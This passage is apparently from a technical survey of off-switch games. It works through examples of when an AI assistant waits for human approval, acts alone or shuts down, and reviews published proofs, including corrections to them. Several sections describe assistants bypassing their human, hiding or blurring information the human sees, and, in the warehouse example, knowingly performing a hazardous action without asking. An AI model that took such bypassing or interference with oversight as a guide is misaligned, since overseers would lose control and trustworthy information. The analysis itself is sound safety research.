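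The first half carries over because off-switch games are a special case of games with common interests. The second half doesn't, because Lehrer and colleagues allow any number of actions, whereas an off-switch game has only two outcomes: the action goes ahead or it doesn't. One structure might do better than another in every game with two outcomes but worse in a game with three.

The simplest counterexample needs just two states. In one structure only the human sees the state, and in the other only the robot does. The robot always waits in the first and never waits in the second, but in both the action goes ahead exactly when it helps, so the two structures are equally good in every off-switch game. If the second half of the theorem were true, each would be at least as informative as the other. But no coordinated garbling can turn one into the other, because a player who sees nothing can't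 learn about the state from noise. The two structures are not equally good in some other games with common interests, such as one in which only the human makes a choice.

In a second counterexample, the robot observes nothing and only what the human sees changes. She then faces an ordinary decision with two options, and the ranking again differs from Blackwell's. Blackwell's 1953 paper had already introduced comparisons restricted to a fixed number of options as a weaker class. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (Bertschinger and Rauh, 2014) gives an example with three equally likely states, which can be pictured as diseases that the tree might have. Test A identifies the disease half the time and otherwise comes back blank. Test B always rules out one of the two diseases that the tree doesn't have, chosen at random.

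For any yes-or-no decision, test A is at least as good as test B. Suppose felling the tree gains the owner 6 if it has either of the first two diseases and loses her 9 if it has the third. When test A identifies the disease, she fells the tree only for the first two and earns (6 + 6 + 0)/3 = 4 on average. When test A comes back blank, she fells the tree and earns (6 + 6 − 9)/3 = 1 on average. These results are equally likely, so test A is worth 2.5. With test B, she should fell the tree only when the test rules out the third disease. This happens a third of the time and earns her 6, so test B is worth 2.

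Yet no amount of noise turns test A into test B. When test A comes back blank, anyone who had to name a disease to rule out would sometimes name the real one, and test B never does that. A decision with three options brings out the difference. Suppose there are three treatments, and each gains 1 unless the tree has one particular disease, in which case it loses 5. After test B, the owner can always pick the treatment that would be harmful only for the excluded disease, and earns 1 every time. After test A, she earns 1 when she knows the disease and −1 on average when she has to guess, which comes to 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh give −2 for this figure, but no prior makes it lower than 0. Test B wins either way.)

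*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems* (2025) repeats this example and notes that such examples need at least three states. With two states, comparing sources by yes-or-no decisions gives the same ranking as Blackwell's order. The first counterexample needs only two states because it changes which player has the information, which can't happen with a single decision-maker.

A correct equivalence needs a different condition. Each pair of policies determines a list of probabilities, one for each state, that the action goes ahead. The expected payoff depends on the policies only through this list, as a weighted sum of its entries, and a suitable choice of payoffs can produce any weights. So one structure is at least as good as another in every off-switch game exactly when every list the players can produce under the second is either a list they can produce under the first or an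 average of such lists. If some list failed this test, there would be payoffs for which it did better than everything the first structure allows. The structures in the two-state counterexample produce the same lists, so neither does better than the other in any off-switch game. When the robot observes nothing and the human decides alone, the condition reduces to one that Bertschinger and Rauh prove for decisions with two options.

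The error has little effect on the rest of the theory. The redundancy result and the claim that better information can't lower the payoff of an optimal pair both need only the first half of the theorem. The converse fails, so a designer who finds that one set of sensors does at least as well as another in every off-switch game can't conclude that the same holds in a task with more than two possible outcomes.

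## Why more information or communication can reduce deference

Better information never lowers the payoff of an optimal policy pair, but it can make the robot wait either more or less often. If the robot's observations are redundant, it can always wait for the human, and if hers are redundant, it never needs to. These extreme cases suggest that a robot would wait more as the human learns more, and less as the robot learns more.

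Garber and colleagues give examples in which a robot defers less when the human has more information or the robot has less. They also give examples in which it defers less when it can tell the human more or she can tell it less. They conclude that simple measures to make an AI system defer, such as informing its user better or limiting what the system sees, may backfire.

### What it means to wait less often

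Garber and colleagues compare robot policies by the set of observations on which the robot waits. A robot waits *strictly less often* if it stops waiting on at least one observation and doesn't start waiting on any new ones. If a robot used to wait only when it saw legacy code and now waits only when it sees modern code, the definition doesn't rank the two policies, even if modern code is much rarer.

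The definition also treats a robot that stops asking and acts alone the same as one that stops asking and shuts itself down. Someone worried about losing control of a machine would mind only the first, so it matters which happens in each example.

A game can have several optimal policy pairs, so a counterexample is clear-cut only if the robot waits after the same observations in all of them.

### A human who learns more

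One counterexample is a variant of the File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions of the operating system. The assistant's code is equally likely to be type A, compatible with versions 1.0 and 2.0, or type B, compatible with versions 1.1 and 2.0. Only the assistant sees the type. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it yields 0.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
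| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first the human sees only the first digit of her version number, so she can't tell 1.0 from 1.1. When she sees a 1, running the code loses half a point on average if it is type A and a full point if it is type B, so she should refuse either way. When she sees a 2, running the code gains 3 points either way. The assistant loses nothing by always asking, and the expected payoff is 3 × 1/3 = 1. Every other plan earns less. (The written proof gives this payoff as 2/3 and swaps the human's two choices. The accompanying diagram has the correct value.)

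Now suppose she sees the full version number. Ideally, the code would run only in the four cells with positive payoffs, which would yield 10/6. But she doesn't know the type, and this would require her to approve type A and refuse type B on version 1.0, and to do the opposite on version 1.1. The best compromise is to accept the loss of 2 points when type A runs on version 1.1. The assistant runs type A without asking and asks about type B, and she refuses only on version 1.0. This plan yields (1 − 2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 4/3 and is the only optimal one.

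The human now knows more and the payoff has risen by a third, but the assistant now bypasses her half the time. The next table shows why by comparing, for each type of code, the average payoff of acting with that of waiting.

| | Act | Wait, if she sees the first digit | Wait, if she sees the full number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Type B | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |

The extra digit leads her to approve code on version 1.1, which is right for type B and wrong for type A. This doubles the value of her answers about type B but cuts the value of her answers about type A by two thirds. The assistant therefore does better to decide about type A without asking her.

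A designer could still require the assistant to ask about everything. The human would then approve on versions 1.1 and 2.0, and the payoff would be 7/6, compared with 1 when she saw only the first digit. She therefore benefits from the extra digit even if the assistant never bypasses her. Letting it bypass her adds another 1/6.

A small improvement in her information can change the assistant's behaviour. Suppose she always sees the first digit correctly, but on a version 1 computer the label that shows the second digit is right only with probability q. The plan in which the assistant runs type A without asking is then worth 4q/3, while the plan in which it always asks and she ignores the second digit is still worth 1. The assistant should therefore switch plans when q passes 75 per cent. If the label improves from 74 to 76 per cent accuracy, the payoff rises by only about 0.013, but the assistant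 goes from always asking to asking half the time. Near the switching point, requiring the assistant to always ask would therefore reduce the payoff very little.

If the human goes from knowing nothing to knowing everything, the assistant's deference rises, falls and rises again.

| What the human sees | Best payoff | When the assistant waits |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | it never needs to |
| first digit of the version | 1 | always |
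| full version | 4/3 | only for type B |
| full version and code type | 5/3 | always |

### A robot that learns less

In another example, an assistant fixes bugs for a programmer who is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. Only she knows which. The assistant sees whether her code has few, some or many bugs, and these three cases are also equally likely. It can try to fix all the bugs, but it sometimes introduces new ones.

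| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

When there are many bugs, fixing them helps either kind of programmer, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. When there are few or some, fixing them helps a novice and harms an expert, so the assistant should ask, and the programmer should approve only if she is a novice. Under this plan, the assistant fixes the bugs in exactly the cells where doing so helps, and the average gain over all six cells is (2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6.

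Suppose someone tries to make the assistant more deferential by giving it a cruder bug counter, which can't tell "some" from "many". Fixing an unknown number of bugs in that range gains an average of half a point for an expert and 3.5 points for a novice. The assistant should now ask only when there are few bugs, whereas before it asked at two of the three bug counts. The payoff falls to 5/3, because an expert with some bugs no longer gets the chance to refuse and loses a point.

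With the cruder counter, the assistant can no longer identify a case in which the human's veto is useful. In this example, the attempt to increase deference reduces both deference and the payoff. An even cruder counter that showed the assistant nothing would increase deference, because the assistant should then always ask.

| What the assistant can tell apart | Best payoff | How often it waits | Payoff lost if it must always ask |
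|---|---|---|---|
| few, some and many bugs | 11/6 | 2/3 of the time | 1/3 |
| few bugs from more | 5/3 | 1/3 of the time | 1/6 |
| nothing | 3/2 | always | 0 |

An assistant that always asks makes no use of its counter, so it earns 3/2 in all three cases. The last column shows how far this falls below the best payoff. The assistant with the best counter waits twice as often as the one with the cruder counter, but requiring it to always ask would reduce its payoff by twice as much. How often a robot chooses to wait is therefore a poor guide to how much payoff would be lost by making it wait every time.

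### Why waiting doesn't follow the payoff

Garber and colleagues explain that new information makes new acted sets possible, and the robot may have to wait more, or wait less, to achieve the best of them.

The earlier test for acted sets shows how many more sets the players can reach when the human has better information. In the game with three versions, they can reach 14 acted sets when the human sees only the first digit, and 34 when she sees the full number. The 20 new sets include the one in which the code runs everywhere except where it loses 5 points. To reach it, the human has to treat versions 1.0 and 1.1 differently when asked about type B, and the assistant has to stop asking about type A. In the bug-fixing game, the better counter raises the number of reachable acted sets from 14 to 46. The best new set treats "some bugs" differently from "many bugs", so the assistant has to start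 asking about "some".

New information can't lower the players' payoff, because they can ignore it and keep their old plan. But it can make the robot wait less often, because the players are trying to maximise their payoff, not how often the robot waits. Similarly, a shopper with a bigger budget can still buy her old basket of goods, but she may prefer one with less bread.

Seeing the full number also changes what the human learns from being asked. She learns nothing when she sees only the first digit, because the assistant always asks. When she sees the full number, it asks only about type B, so she learns the type. Garber and colleagues interpret their examples as cases in which the most useful bit for the robot to convey by waiting has changed, and the robot conveys the new bit by waiting after fewer of its possible observations.

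### Letting the players send messages

If a robot bypasses the human because she lacks its information, an obvious remedy is to let it tell her what it has seen. Garber and colleagues model this as *cheap talk*, meaning messages that affect the payoff only through what the receiver does. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel introduced the standard model of such messages in 1982. Benavoli and colleagues also start by assuming cheap talk in their signalling game, where the human's message to the robot is a record of choices she has made.

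Communication adds one round to the off-switch game. After making their observations, both players simultaneously send one message from their own fixed lists, and play then continues as before. A player's message can depend only on their own observation, but their later choice can also depend on the message they received. If each list contains only one message, the players can't communicate anything and the game is the ordinary PO-OSG.

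Lengthening either player's list of messages never lowers the optimal payoff, because the players can leave the extra messages unused. If a player has at least one message for each observation they could make, they can report exactly what they have seen. The other player then knows that observation too, so the result about redundant observations applies. It implies that some optimal pair has the robot always wait if the robot can report everything, and some optimal pair has it never wait if the human can.

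In the original File Deletion Game, each player has two possible observations, so one bit from either player is enough for them to earn 2, the most anyone could earn knowing both observations. The human can make every decision if the assistant tells her the code type, and the assistant can make every decision if she tells it her version. The direction of the message therefore determines who can be left in charge without lowering the payoff.

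A designer can keep the human's veto in that second arrangement. Once the assistant knows her version, it can discard any code that would do harm and ask permission to run the rest. If she always approves, the payoff is still 2. The theorem shows only that the robot *need* never wait, so it doesn't rule out this plan.

The test for acted sets extends to games with messages:

- If the robot has k messages, the human can follow a different rule for each one. The columns in which the robot waits can therefore take up to k different forms, where previously they all had to be the same.
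- If the human has k messages, they divide the rows of the table into k groups. The robot can treat each group as a smaller game of its own.

A robot therefore often needs far fewer messages than it has observations. It can send an instruction instead of a description of what it has seen, such as "approve this if you have version 2.0", and the human can apply it to what she knows. If she has only two possible observations, there are only four such instructions: approve always, never, only on version 1.0 or only on version 2.0. Four messages are then enough for perfect coordination, even if the robot has a million possible sensor readings. The robot always waits for the human, although its message has already determined how she will respond to each version.

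### One bit from the human

A robot may wait less when the human tells it less, as the next example shows, even though a fully informed robot never needs to wait. The human sees a number from 1 to 4, the robot sees one of five letters, and all 20 combinations are equally likely.

| | Robot sees X | Robot sees A | Robot sees B | Robot sees C | Robot sees D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | +10 | +1 | +1 | −30 | −30 |
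| Human sees 2 | −30 | +1 | −30 | −30 | −30 |
| Human sees 3 | +10 | −30 | −30 | +1 | +1 |
| Human sees 4 | −30 | −30 | −30 | +1 | −30 |

Without messages, the players should pursue the two gains of 10. The robot waits when it sees X, and the human approves when she sees 1 or 3. The robot shuts down on any other letter, because if it waited, she would approve a loss of 30 along with a gain of 1, and acting without her would be even worse. They earn 20/20 = 1 on average.

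Suppose she can now send one bit, and uses it to say whether her number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). She still approves only when her number is 1 or 3. The robot's best response is as follows.

| | X | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reports 1 or 2 | wait | act | wait | shut down | shut down |
| She reports 3 or 4 | wait | shut down | shut down | act | wait |

The action now goes ahead in all eight cells with a gain and in none with a loss, so the payoff is 26/20 = 1.3. The robot still waits whenever it sees X. It also waits when it sees B and the human reports the lower half, or when it sees D and the human reports the upper half. It therefore waits 40 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent without the one-bit report. In this example, the robot waits less often when the human can communicate less.

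No other use of the bit works as well. The action helps on one of the letters A and C and harms on the other, and the two letters switch roles between the two halves of the table. If she sent the same message for 1 and 4, for example, the robot would have to ask about both A and C, and she would have to approve one and refuse the other without knowing which letter it had seen. The original File Deletion Game has this obstacle, and her bit removes it.

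With the bit, the robot also acts without permission 20 per cent of the time, on A and C. Without it, the robot never does, because it shuts down whenever it doesn't wait. The bit therefore makes the robot more deferential as measured by how often it asks, but less so as measured by how often it bypasses the human.

A rule against acting without asking would lower the payoff only slightly here, from 1.3 to 1.2, which is still better than having no bit. The robot would ask about A and C in the cases where it would otherwise act, and the human would refuse on 2 and 4. If the robot *always* had to ask, the payoff would fall to zero, because every row of the table has a negative total and the human would refuse everything.

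The robot waits more when her list of messages grows from one to two, but if she had four, she could report her exact number and the robot would never need to wait.

Letting the human say more can also prevent other kinds of misbehaviour. Emmons and colleagues study an assistant that hides information from a human who looks only at the immediate outcomes of her choices. By limiting what she sees, the assistant can make her choices reveal her preferences. If she can state her preferences directly, the assistant no longer has this reason to interfere.

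### One more message for the robot

The last counterexample concerns messages from the robot, which are supposed to make waiting more attractive. The abstract of the 2024 paper highlights that limited communication can make an AI system defer less, even though it reduces the difference between what the two players know. The published example doesn't quite prove this result, but it does after a small change to one number.

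In the example, the robot sees A1, A2 or A3. A1 and A2 each have probability p, which can be any number below one half, and A3 has probability 1 − 2p. The human sees B1, B2, B3 or B4 with equal probability, whatever the robot sees. The payoffs are larger for rarer observations, so it is easier to work with each payoff multiplied by the probability of the robot's observation. The expected payoff is then a quarter of the sum of these products over the pairs of observations for which the players act.

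| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | +5 | −10 | −1 |
| B2 | −10 | +5 | −1 |
| B3 | −10 | −10 | +1 |
| B4 | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Without messages, the robot should always wait. The human can't tell which column she is being asked about, so she approves only on B4, for a total of 30. If the robot acted alone on A3, it would collect 9 there, and the human's approvals on the other two columns would add 20, for a total of 29.

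With three messages, the robot can tell the human what it observed and again always wait. The human then acts on every gain and avoids every loss, for a total of 41.

Garber and colleagues claim that with two messages the robot's only optimal plan is to act alone on A3 and use the messages to tell the human whether it has seen A1 or A2. She can then approve on B1 and B4 if the robot has seen A1, and on B2 and B4 if it has seen A2. This plan collects 15 from each of the A1 and A2 columns and 9 from A3, or 39 in total. The robot would wait only when it sees A1 or A2, which happens with probability 2p, and this can be arbitrarily small.

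But the list of alternatives in their proof omits a plan that does equally well. In this plan, the robot always waits, and it sends one message for "A1 or A3" and the other for A2. If the human hears "A1 or A3", she approves on B1, which adds 5 − 1 = 4, and on B4, which adds 20. If she hears A2, she approves on B2 and B4, which adds 15. The total is again 39. A robot that always waits is therefore also optimal with two messages, so the example doesn't show that the extra message must reduce waiting. The conference version states the same result but leaves the proof to the full version, so it offers no other example.

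The following repair appears in neither version. Raise the entry for B3 and A3 from 1 to 1.5, which means changing the original payoff from 1/(1 − 2p) to 1.5/(1 − 2p). Acting alone on A3 now collects 9.5. The plans that pool A3 with another observation gain nothing from the change, because the human still refuses on B3. The totals become:

| Messages the robot can send | Best total if it always waits | Best total if it acts alone on A3 | How often it waits in the optimal plan |
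|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 29.5 | always |
| 2 | 39 | 39.5 | with probability 2p |
| 3 | 41.5 | 39.5 | always |

The optimal plan in each row is now unique, apart from which message stands for what, so the result holds. Any entry strictly between 1 and 2 would work. The published value of 1 is on the boundary of that range, so it produces a tie.

Garber and colleagues also claim that an example of this kind exists for every number of messages, but their proof covers only the step from one message to two. Adding observations that follow the pattern of A1 and A2 can extend the repaired example to longer lists of messages. The losses in the A3 column must be small, and the gain on B3 must be less than the sum of those losses but more than the sum of all but one of them.

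The extra message reduces waiting because it lets the robot ask more specific questions. With two messages and three observations to ask about, one message would have to cover two observations, and the human would sometimes answer wrongly. If the robot stops asking about A3, each message can stand for exactly one observation. With a third message, the robot can ask about all three again.

The drop in waiting may be less alarming than it seems. If p is 0.01, the robot sees A3 98 per cent of the time, and the payoffs there range from about −1 to +10. On A1 and A2, they range from −1,000 to +1,000. With two messages, the robot handles the common, low-stakes cases alone and consults the human about the rare ones in which a mistake would be very serious. Many people would want a human assistant to work the same way.

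The robot also gains very little by bypassing her. The average payoff (the total divided by four) is 9.875 under the optimal plan with two messages and 9.75 under the best plan in which the robot always waits. A designer who wanted to keep the human in charge could require the robot to wait every time and lose little more than 1 per cent of the payoff.

### How common the effect might be

These examples prove that better information or more communication can reduce deference, but Garber and colleagues leave open whether the examples are "natural" in the sense of arising frequently in the real world.

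The examples don't depend on exact numbers, except for the published version of the last one. In the game with three versions, the optimal plans before and after the human learns the second digit would stay the same even if each payoff moved up or down by any amount less than half a point. The same is true of the bug-fixing game with either the better or the cruder counter. A designer therefore can't dismiss the effect as a coincidence that would disappear if the payoffs were slightly different.

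In some simple games, however, deference changes as one would expect. In the earlier garden example, the owner has a tree surgeon's report and the robot has its own sensor, which is right 75 per cent of the time. The next table shows what the robot should do as the report becomes more accurate.

| Accuracy of the owner's report | When the robot waits |
|---|---|
| 50 to 67% | it never needs to |
| 67 to 82% | when its sensor is against felling |
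| above 82% | always |

If her report stays at 80 per cent accuracy and the robot's sensor improves instead, the robot goes through the same stages in the opposite order. It always waits while the sensor is below about 73 per cent accuracy. Between 73 and 86 per cent, it waits only when the sensor reading counts against felling, and above 86 per cent it never needs to wait. Both players in this game are estimating the same thing, so whether the robot waits depends only on whose evidence is strong enough to overrule the other's.

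In the game with three versions, by contrast, the value of the code depends on how well the two observations fit together. Type A works on version 1.0 but not on 1.1, while type B works on 1.1 but not on 1.0. When the human learns her exact version, she therefore becomes a better judge of one type and a worse judge of the other. Software compatibility has this structure, so the example is plausible, but many decisions don't have it.

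The bug-fixing game is more ordinary. More bugs make fixing them more worthwhile for both kinds of programmer, and the assistant waits less only because its cruder counter groups a doubtful case with a clear one. Many real sensors and summaries also group different cases together. A designer who gives a robot coarser information, hoping it will ask more often, should therefore check whether this hides the cases in which it would have asked.

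## A human who learns nothing from being asked, over one round and many (2024 to 2026)

In an optimal policy pair, the human knows under what conditions the robot asks. The file assistant asks only about modern code, so when it asks, she learns that its code is modern. Someone who clicks through an approval prompt may not make that inference. Garber and colleagues therefore also study an *unaware* human, who chooses ON or OFF from her own observation alone and infers nothing from the robot's decision to wait.

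If h is what she has seen, she chooses ON when

E[u_a(S) − u_o(S) | h] > 0

and OFF when this average is negative. If it is zero, she may do either. This policy is right for a robot that always asks, but it can be wrong for one that asks selectively. The robot knows that she chooses this way and picks its best response.

### Why study her

One reason is that people often seem to reason this way. In *level-k* models of play, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a higher-level player makes the best response to an opponent she assumes is at some lower level. A robot that chose at random would ask equally often whatever it had seen, so its questions would carry no information. The unaware human makes the best response to that robot, which puts her at level 1. Garber and colleagues cite experiments by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) and by Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in which people who couldn't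 coordinate beforehand tended to play at level 1 or 2. This evidence applies better to a user's first encounter with an assistant than to the hundredth, when she has had time to learn its habits.

Eyster and Rabin (2005) introduced *cursed equilibrium* to model a similar mistake. A cursed player partly or wholly misses the connection between what other people do and what they know. On one interpretation, she has a false belief about how they behave. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports evidence against this interpretation from an experiment by Nagel and colleagues (2025), in which subjects bid against computer players that copied the subjects' own past behaviour. The result suggests that people can make the mistake even when they are well placed to know how the other side behaves. If so, telling users in which situations their assistant asks may not be enough for them to learn from being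 asked.

Timing may also matter. According to *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (2022), people are probably more likely to ignore what an action reveals if they haven't seen the action. A user who sets a rule in advance, such as "run anything on my version 2.0 machines", would then resemble the unaware human more closely than a user who answers each request as it appears.

The game is also easy to solve when the human is unaware. Finding an optimal policy pair is NP-complete, but an unaware human's policy takes one pass through the table to compute, and the robot's best response takes a second. With 300 possible observations for each player, that means reading 90,000 cells twice instead of trying 2³⁰⁰ policies.

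Finally, she ignores all communication from the robot, explicit or implicit, so comparing her with an aware human measures the value of that communication alone. The next table gives this comparison for four of the earlier games.

| Game | Best payoff with an unaware human | Best payoff with an aware human |
|---|---|---|
| File Deletion | 7/4 | 7/4 |
| File Deletion, if modern code on version 1.0 loses only 2 | 5/4 | 7/4 |
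| Two digits, action pays if they differ | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Ten digits, action pays if they match | 0 | 1 |

In the last game, the human would always refuse, because nine of the ten cells in each row are losses. The robot can't tell her that it asks only when it sees a 7.

Her unawareness reduces the payoff by at most V minus the larger of H and R. The robot can always wait for her, which still earns H, the most she could earn by deciding alone, or never wait, which earns R, the most it could earn by deciding alone. Its best response is at least as good as either plan.

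### When the human does worse by knowing more

Better information for either player never lowers the best payoff when the human is aware. When she is unaware, this still holds for the robot's information, because her policy doesn't depend on what the robot sees or does. The robot can therefore treat her as part of its surroundings and faces an ordinary decision by itself, so the old theorem on the value of information applies.

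The guarantee fails for the human's own information. Garber and colleagues prove this with a game in which she sees a number from 1 to 3, the robot sees one of two letters, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Robot sees A | Robot sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Human sees 2 | +2 | −3 |
| Human sees 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she sees the exact number. The action is then worth 1 on average when the number is 1, −1/2 when it is 2 and −4 when it is 3, so she approves only when it is 1. Waiting is worth 1/3 to the robot whichever letter it sees, while acting alone is worth −1/3 on A and −2 on B. The robot therefore always waits, and the payoff is (1 + 1)/6 = 1/3.

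Now suppose she can see only whether the number is a 3. If it isn't, the average over the four remaining cells is (1 + 2 + 1 − 3)/4 = 1/4, so she approves. The robot should still wait on A, where her approval is worth (1 + 2)/3 = 1. On B her approval would be worth (1 − 3)/3 = −2/3, so the robot shuts down. The payoff is (1 + 2)/6 = 1/2, which is 50% more than before even though she knows less.

When she sees the exact number, she refuses on 2 because she fears the loss of 3 in column B. She ignores that the robot could have protected her from that loss by asking only about A. When she can't tell 2 from 1, she approves both, and the robot removes the bad cases before they reach her.

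| | She sees the exact number | She sees only whether it is a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware human, robot must always ask | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Unaware human, robot may make any move | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Aware human, robot may make any move | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the first row, where the human decides without the robot filtering her cases, the exact number is useful to her. It does harm only in the second row, where the robot could filter the cases she sees but she chooses as if it didn't. An aware human would know when asked that the robot had seen an A, so she would approve on both 1 and 2, and the exact number would do no harm.

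A robot that could choose what the unaware human sees would therefore have a reason to blur the number. This would benefit her too, because both players have the same payoff. With an aware human, the robot could do just as well by telling her that it has seen an A, but the unaware human ignores messages.

### Robots that interfere with what people see

Garber and colleagues compare this result with Emmons and colleagues' finding that an assistant may do best by hiding information from a human whose goals it fully shares. Emmons and colleagues call this *interference* with the human's observations and give three reasons for it.

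One reason for an assistant to hide information from a human is that it knows something she doesn't. In one example, a programmer lists the available versions of CUDA, a software package, and picks one to install. She gains 1 if it is compatible with the rest of her software and 0 otherwise. Only the assistant knows which versions are compatible, and all it can do is remove entries from the list. Its best policy is to remove every incompatible version. She can then take the shortened list at face value, as a human unaware of the removals would, and still make the right choice.

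Removing an entry is interference when considered alone, since a full list holds more information than a list with gaps. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she can infer from the shortened list which versions are compatible, which she couldn't do from the full list. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies that avoids it in this second sense. Blurring the number is interference even in the second sense, because the robot would blur it in the same way whatever letter it had seen. The robot destroys information, and it has a reason to do so only because the human isn't responding optimally.

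An assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, provided that the human plays her part in an optimal pair of policies. Suppose an assistant is installing CUDA on a remote machine that keeps no logs by default, and the installation works half the time. Running an experiment gains the user 1 point if the installation worked and loses her 2 if it didn't. Without a log, she should not run the experiment, since she would lose half a point on average. If the assistant switches logging on, she runs the experiment only after a success and gains half a point on average, so the assistant should reveal its own failures.

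The second reason is to learn the preferences of a human who simply picks whichever option looks better. Suppose she is choosing between two computers that differ only in a detail she hardly cares about. An assistant could make one look like a different type of machine and learn from her choice which type she prefers. It might use this knowledge later when choosing a machine for her.

Human error is the third reason, and it applies even if neither player has private information. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A long manual page gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, which she then expects to be worth 4 on average. She makes mistakes according to the error curve given earlier, with β = 1. After reading the summary, she chooses correctly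 98.2 per cent of the time and gets 3.93 on average. After reading the manual, she nearly always chooses correctly when the better setting is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average is then 3.86, so the assistant should give her the summary.

The manual's length has no effect in this model. The human does worse with the manual only because the error curve makes people careless when differences are small, and the exact values sometimes show her that the difference is small.

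Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among products whose value depends on one number that she sees and another that only the assistant may see. The assistant can hide products from her. Hiding a bad one passes on what the assistant knows, but it also prevents her from using what she knew about that product. The more the assistant could see, the stronger its incentive to hide products.

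If the assistant can report everything it has seen, the first reason to interfere disappears. Emmons and colleagues still expect interference to matter in practice, because messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them. A supervisor who sees only the shortened list can't tell whether the assistant shortened it for her benefit.

### Deference without a signal

Garber and colleagues show that a robot can defer less after the human learns more, or after the robot itself learns less, even when the human draws no conclusions from being asked. Earlier examples of these surprising effects came from optimal policy pairs in which she could draw such conclusions.

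The same two examples appear again. In the game with three versions of the operating system, the unaware human refuses on version 1 when she sees only the first digit, since running the code loses 3/4 on average. When she sees the full number, the average payoffs from running the code are −2 for version 1.0, +1/2 for 1.1 and +3 for 2.0, so she refuses only on 1.0. (The written proof gives −3 for version 1.0, which doesn't affect her choice.) In the bug-fixing game, the averages are +3 for a novice and −1 for an expert, so only the novice approves. She follows the same policies in the optimal pairs, and the robot's best responses are also the same, so it again asks less in both examples.

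This result weakens Garber and colleagues' explanation that the robot waits less because the most useful bit for it to convey has changed. Here the human would make the same choice without the bit.

### A warehouse robot that has to pay to ask

In the games above, asking is free and the players meet only once. Tong changes both. In the 2026 game, the human privately knows her values and the robot privately knows the quality of its proposed action. The robot either goes ahead or asks, which costs c_ask. If it asks, she either trusts it or oversees it, which costs c_ov. If she oversees it, she can switch it off. The interface comes from *The Oversight Game* (2025), which has no private information of this kind.

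In the example, the warehouse robot mentioned earlier proposes a fast grasp from the top of a storage rack. The grasp is hazardous if the shelf bracket is damaged, and only the robot can detect the damage. The operator sees only what happens after the grasp.

| Outcome | Probability if hazardous | Probability if safe | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack topples and blocks the aisle | 0.70 | 0 | −1,000 |
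| item drops | 0.20 | 0 | −700 |
| normal pick, unstable later | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| pick 30 per cent faster | 0 | 0.80 | +500 |
| faster, slightly misaligned | 0 | 0.15 | +200 |

The robot knows which column of probabilities applies, and the operator knows the values in the last column. Neither can work out the expected payoff alone. A hazardous grasp is worth

f_1H = 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840

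and a safe one is worth

f_1L = 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430

The operator might instead be a tolerant type who never wants to stop the grasp. Let b be the robot's probability that she is the careful type in the table, and q the prior probability that the grasp is hazardous. In the example, b is 0.5, q is 0.30, asking costs 100 and overseeing is free.

Suppose the two have agreed that the robot asks only if the grasp is hazardous. When it asks, a careful operator knows that the grasp would cost 840, so she stops it. The robot pays c_ask every time it asks, and with probability b it avoids the harm at the price of her oversight. Asking about a hazardous grasp is therefore worthwhile when b(−f_1H − c_ov) > c_ask, that is, when b is above

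b* = c_ask / (−f_1H − c_ov)

In the warehouse this threshold is 100/840, or about 0.12. The robot should ask, because b is 0.5, which is above the threshold. Compared with never asking, this gains the robot and the operator an average of 0.30 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96. How common hazards are affects this gain but not the threshold, because the operator already knows from the request that there is a hazard.

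Now take an operator who doesn't treat the request as a warning. She goes by her prior, so in her view the grasp is worth (1 − q)f_1L + q × f_1H. She stops it only if this is less than −c_ov, the value of overseeing and switching off. Solving for q, she intervenes only if q is above

q* = (f_1L + c_ov) / (f_1L − f_1H)

This is 430/1,270, or about 0.34. At a prior of 0.30, the grasp looks worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so she lets it go ahead even when the robot asks. The robot can predict that asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing her decision, so it doesn't ask and carries out a grasp it knows to be hazardous.

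Tong calls this operator *myopic*. In a single round, the operator reasons like Garber and colleagues' unaware human, except that overseeing also reduces the payoff. The next table shows how much the two players gain compared with having a robot that never asks.

| Prior probability of a hazard | She treats a request as a warning | She goes by her prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 32 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 96 | 0 |
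| 0.35 | 112 | 112 |
| 0.50 | 160 | 160 |

Above q*, her prior already leads her to stop anything she is asked about, so being unaware causes no loss. She stops nothing below q*, so the loss is greatest just below that threshold, where the operator thinks well of the robot but is almost worried enough to intervene.

### Making a request count as a warning

Tong describes q* as the price of communication that isn't credible, and suggests designing the interface so that requests are credible, or rare enough to be informative. How credible they must be depends on how much she trusts the robot to begin with. Let t be her probability that the robot asks about everything, and 1 − t her probability that it asks only about hazards. After a request, she should put the probability of a hazard at

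q / (q + (1 − q)t)

With a prior of 0.30, this exceeds q* whenever t is below 0.84, so she only needs to think there is about a one in six chance that a request is a warning. With a prior of 0.10, t must be below 0.22, so she has to be nearly 80 per cent sure that it is a warning. A robot with a good safety record therefore needs a clearer way to warn her.

The example also shows what a rule that the robot must always ask would do. These are the average payoffs for a careful operator:

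| Robot's policy | Operator's response | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| never asks | none needed | 49 |
| always asks | lets everything through | −51 |
| asks only about hazards | ignores the warning | 19 |
| asks only about hazards | heeds the warning | 271 |

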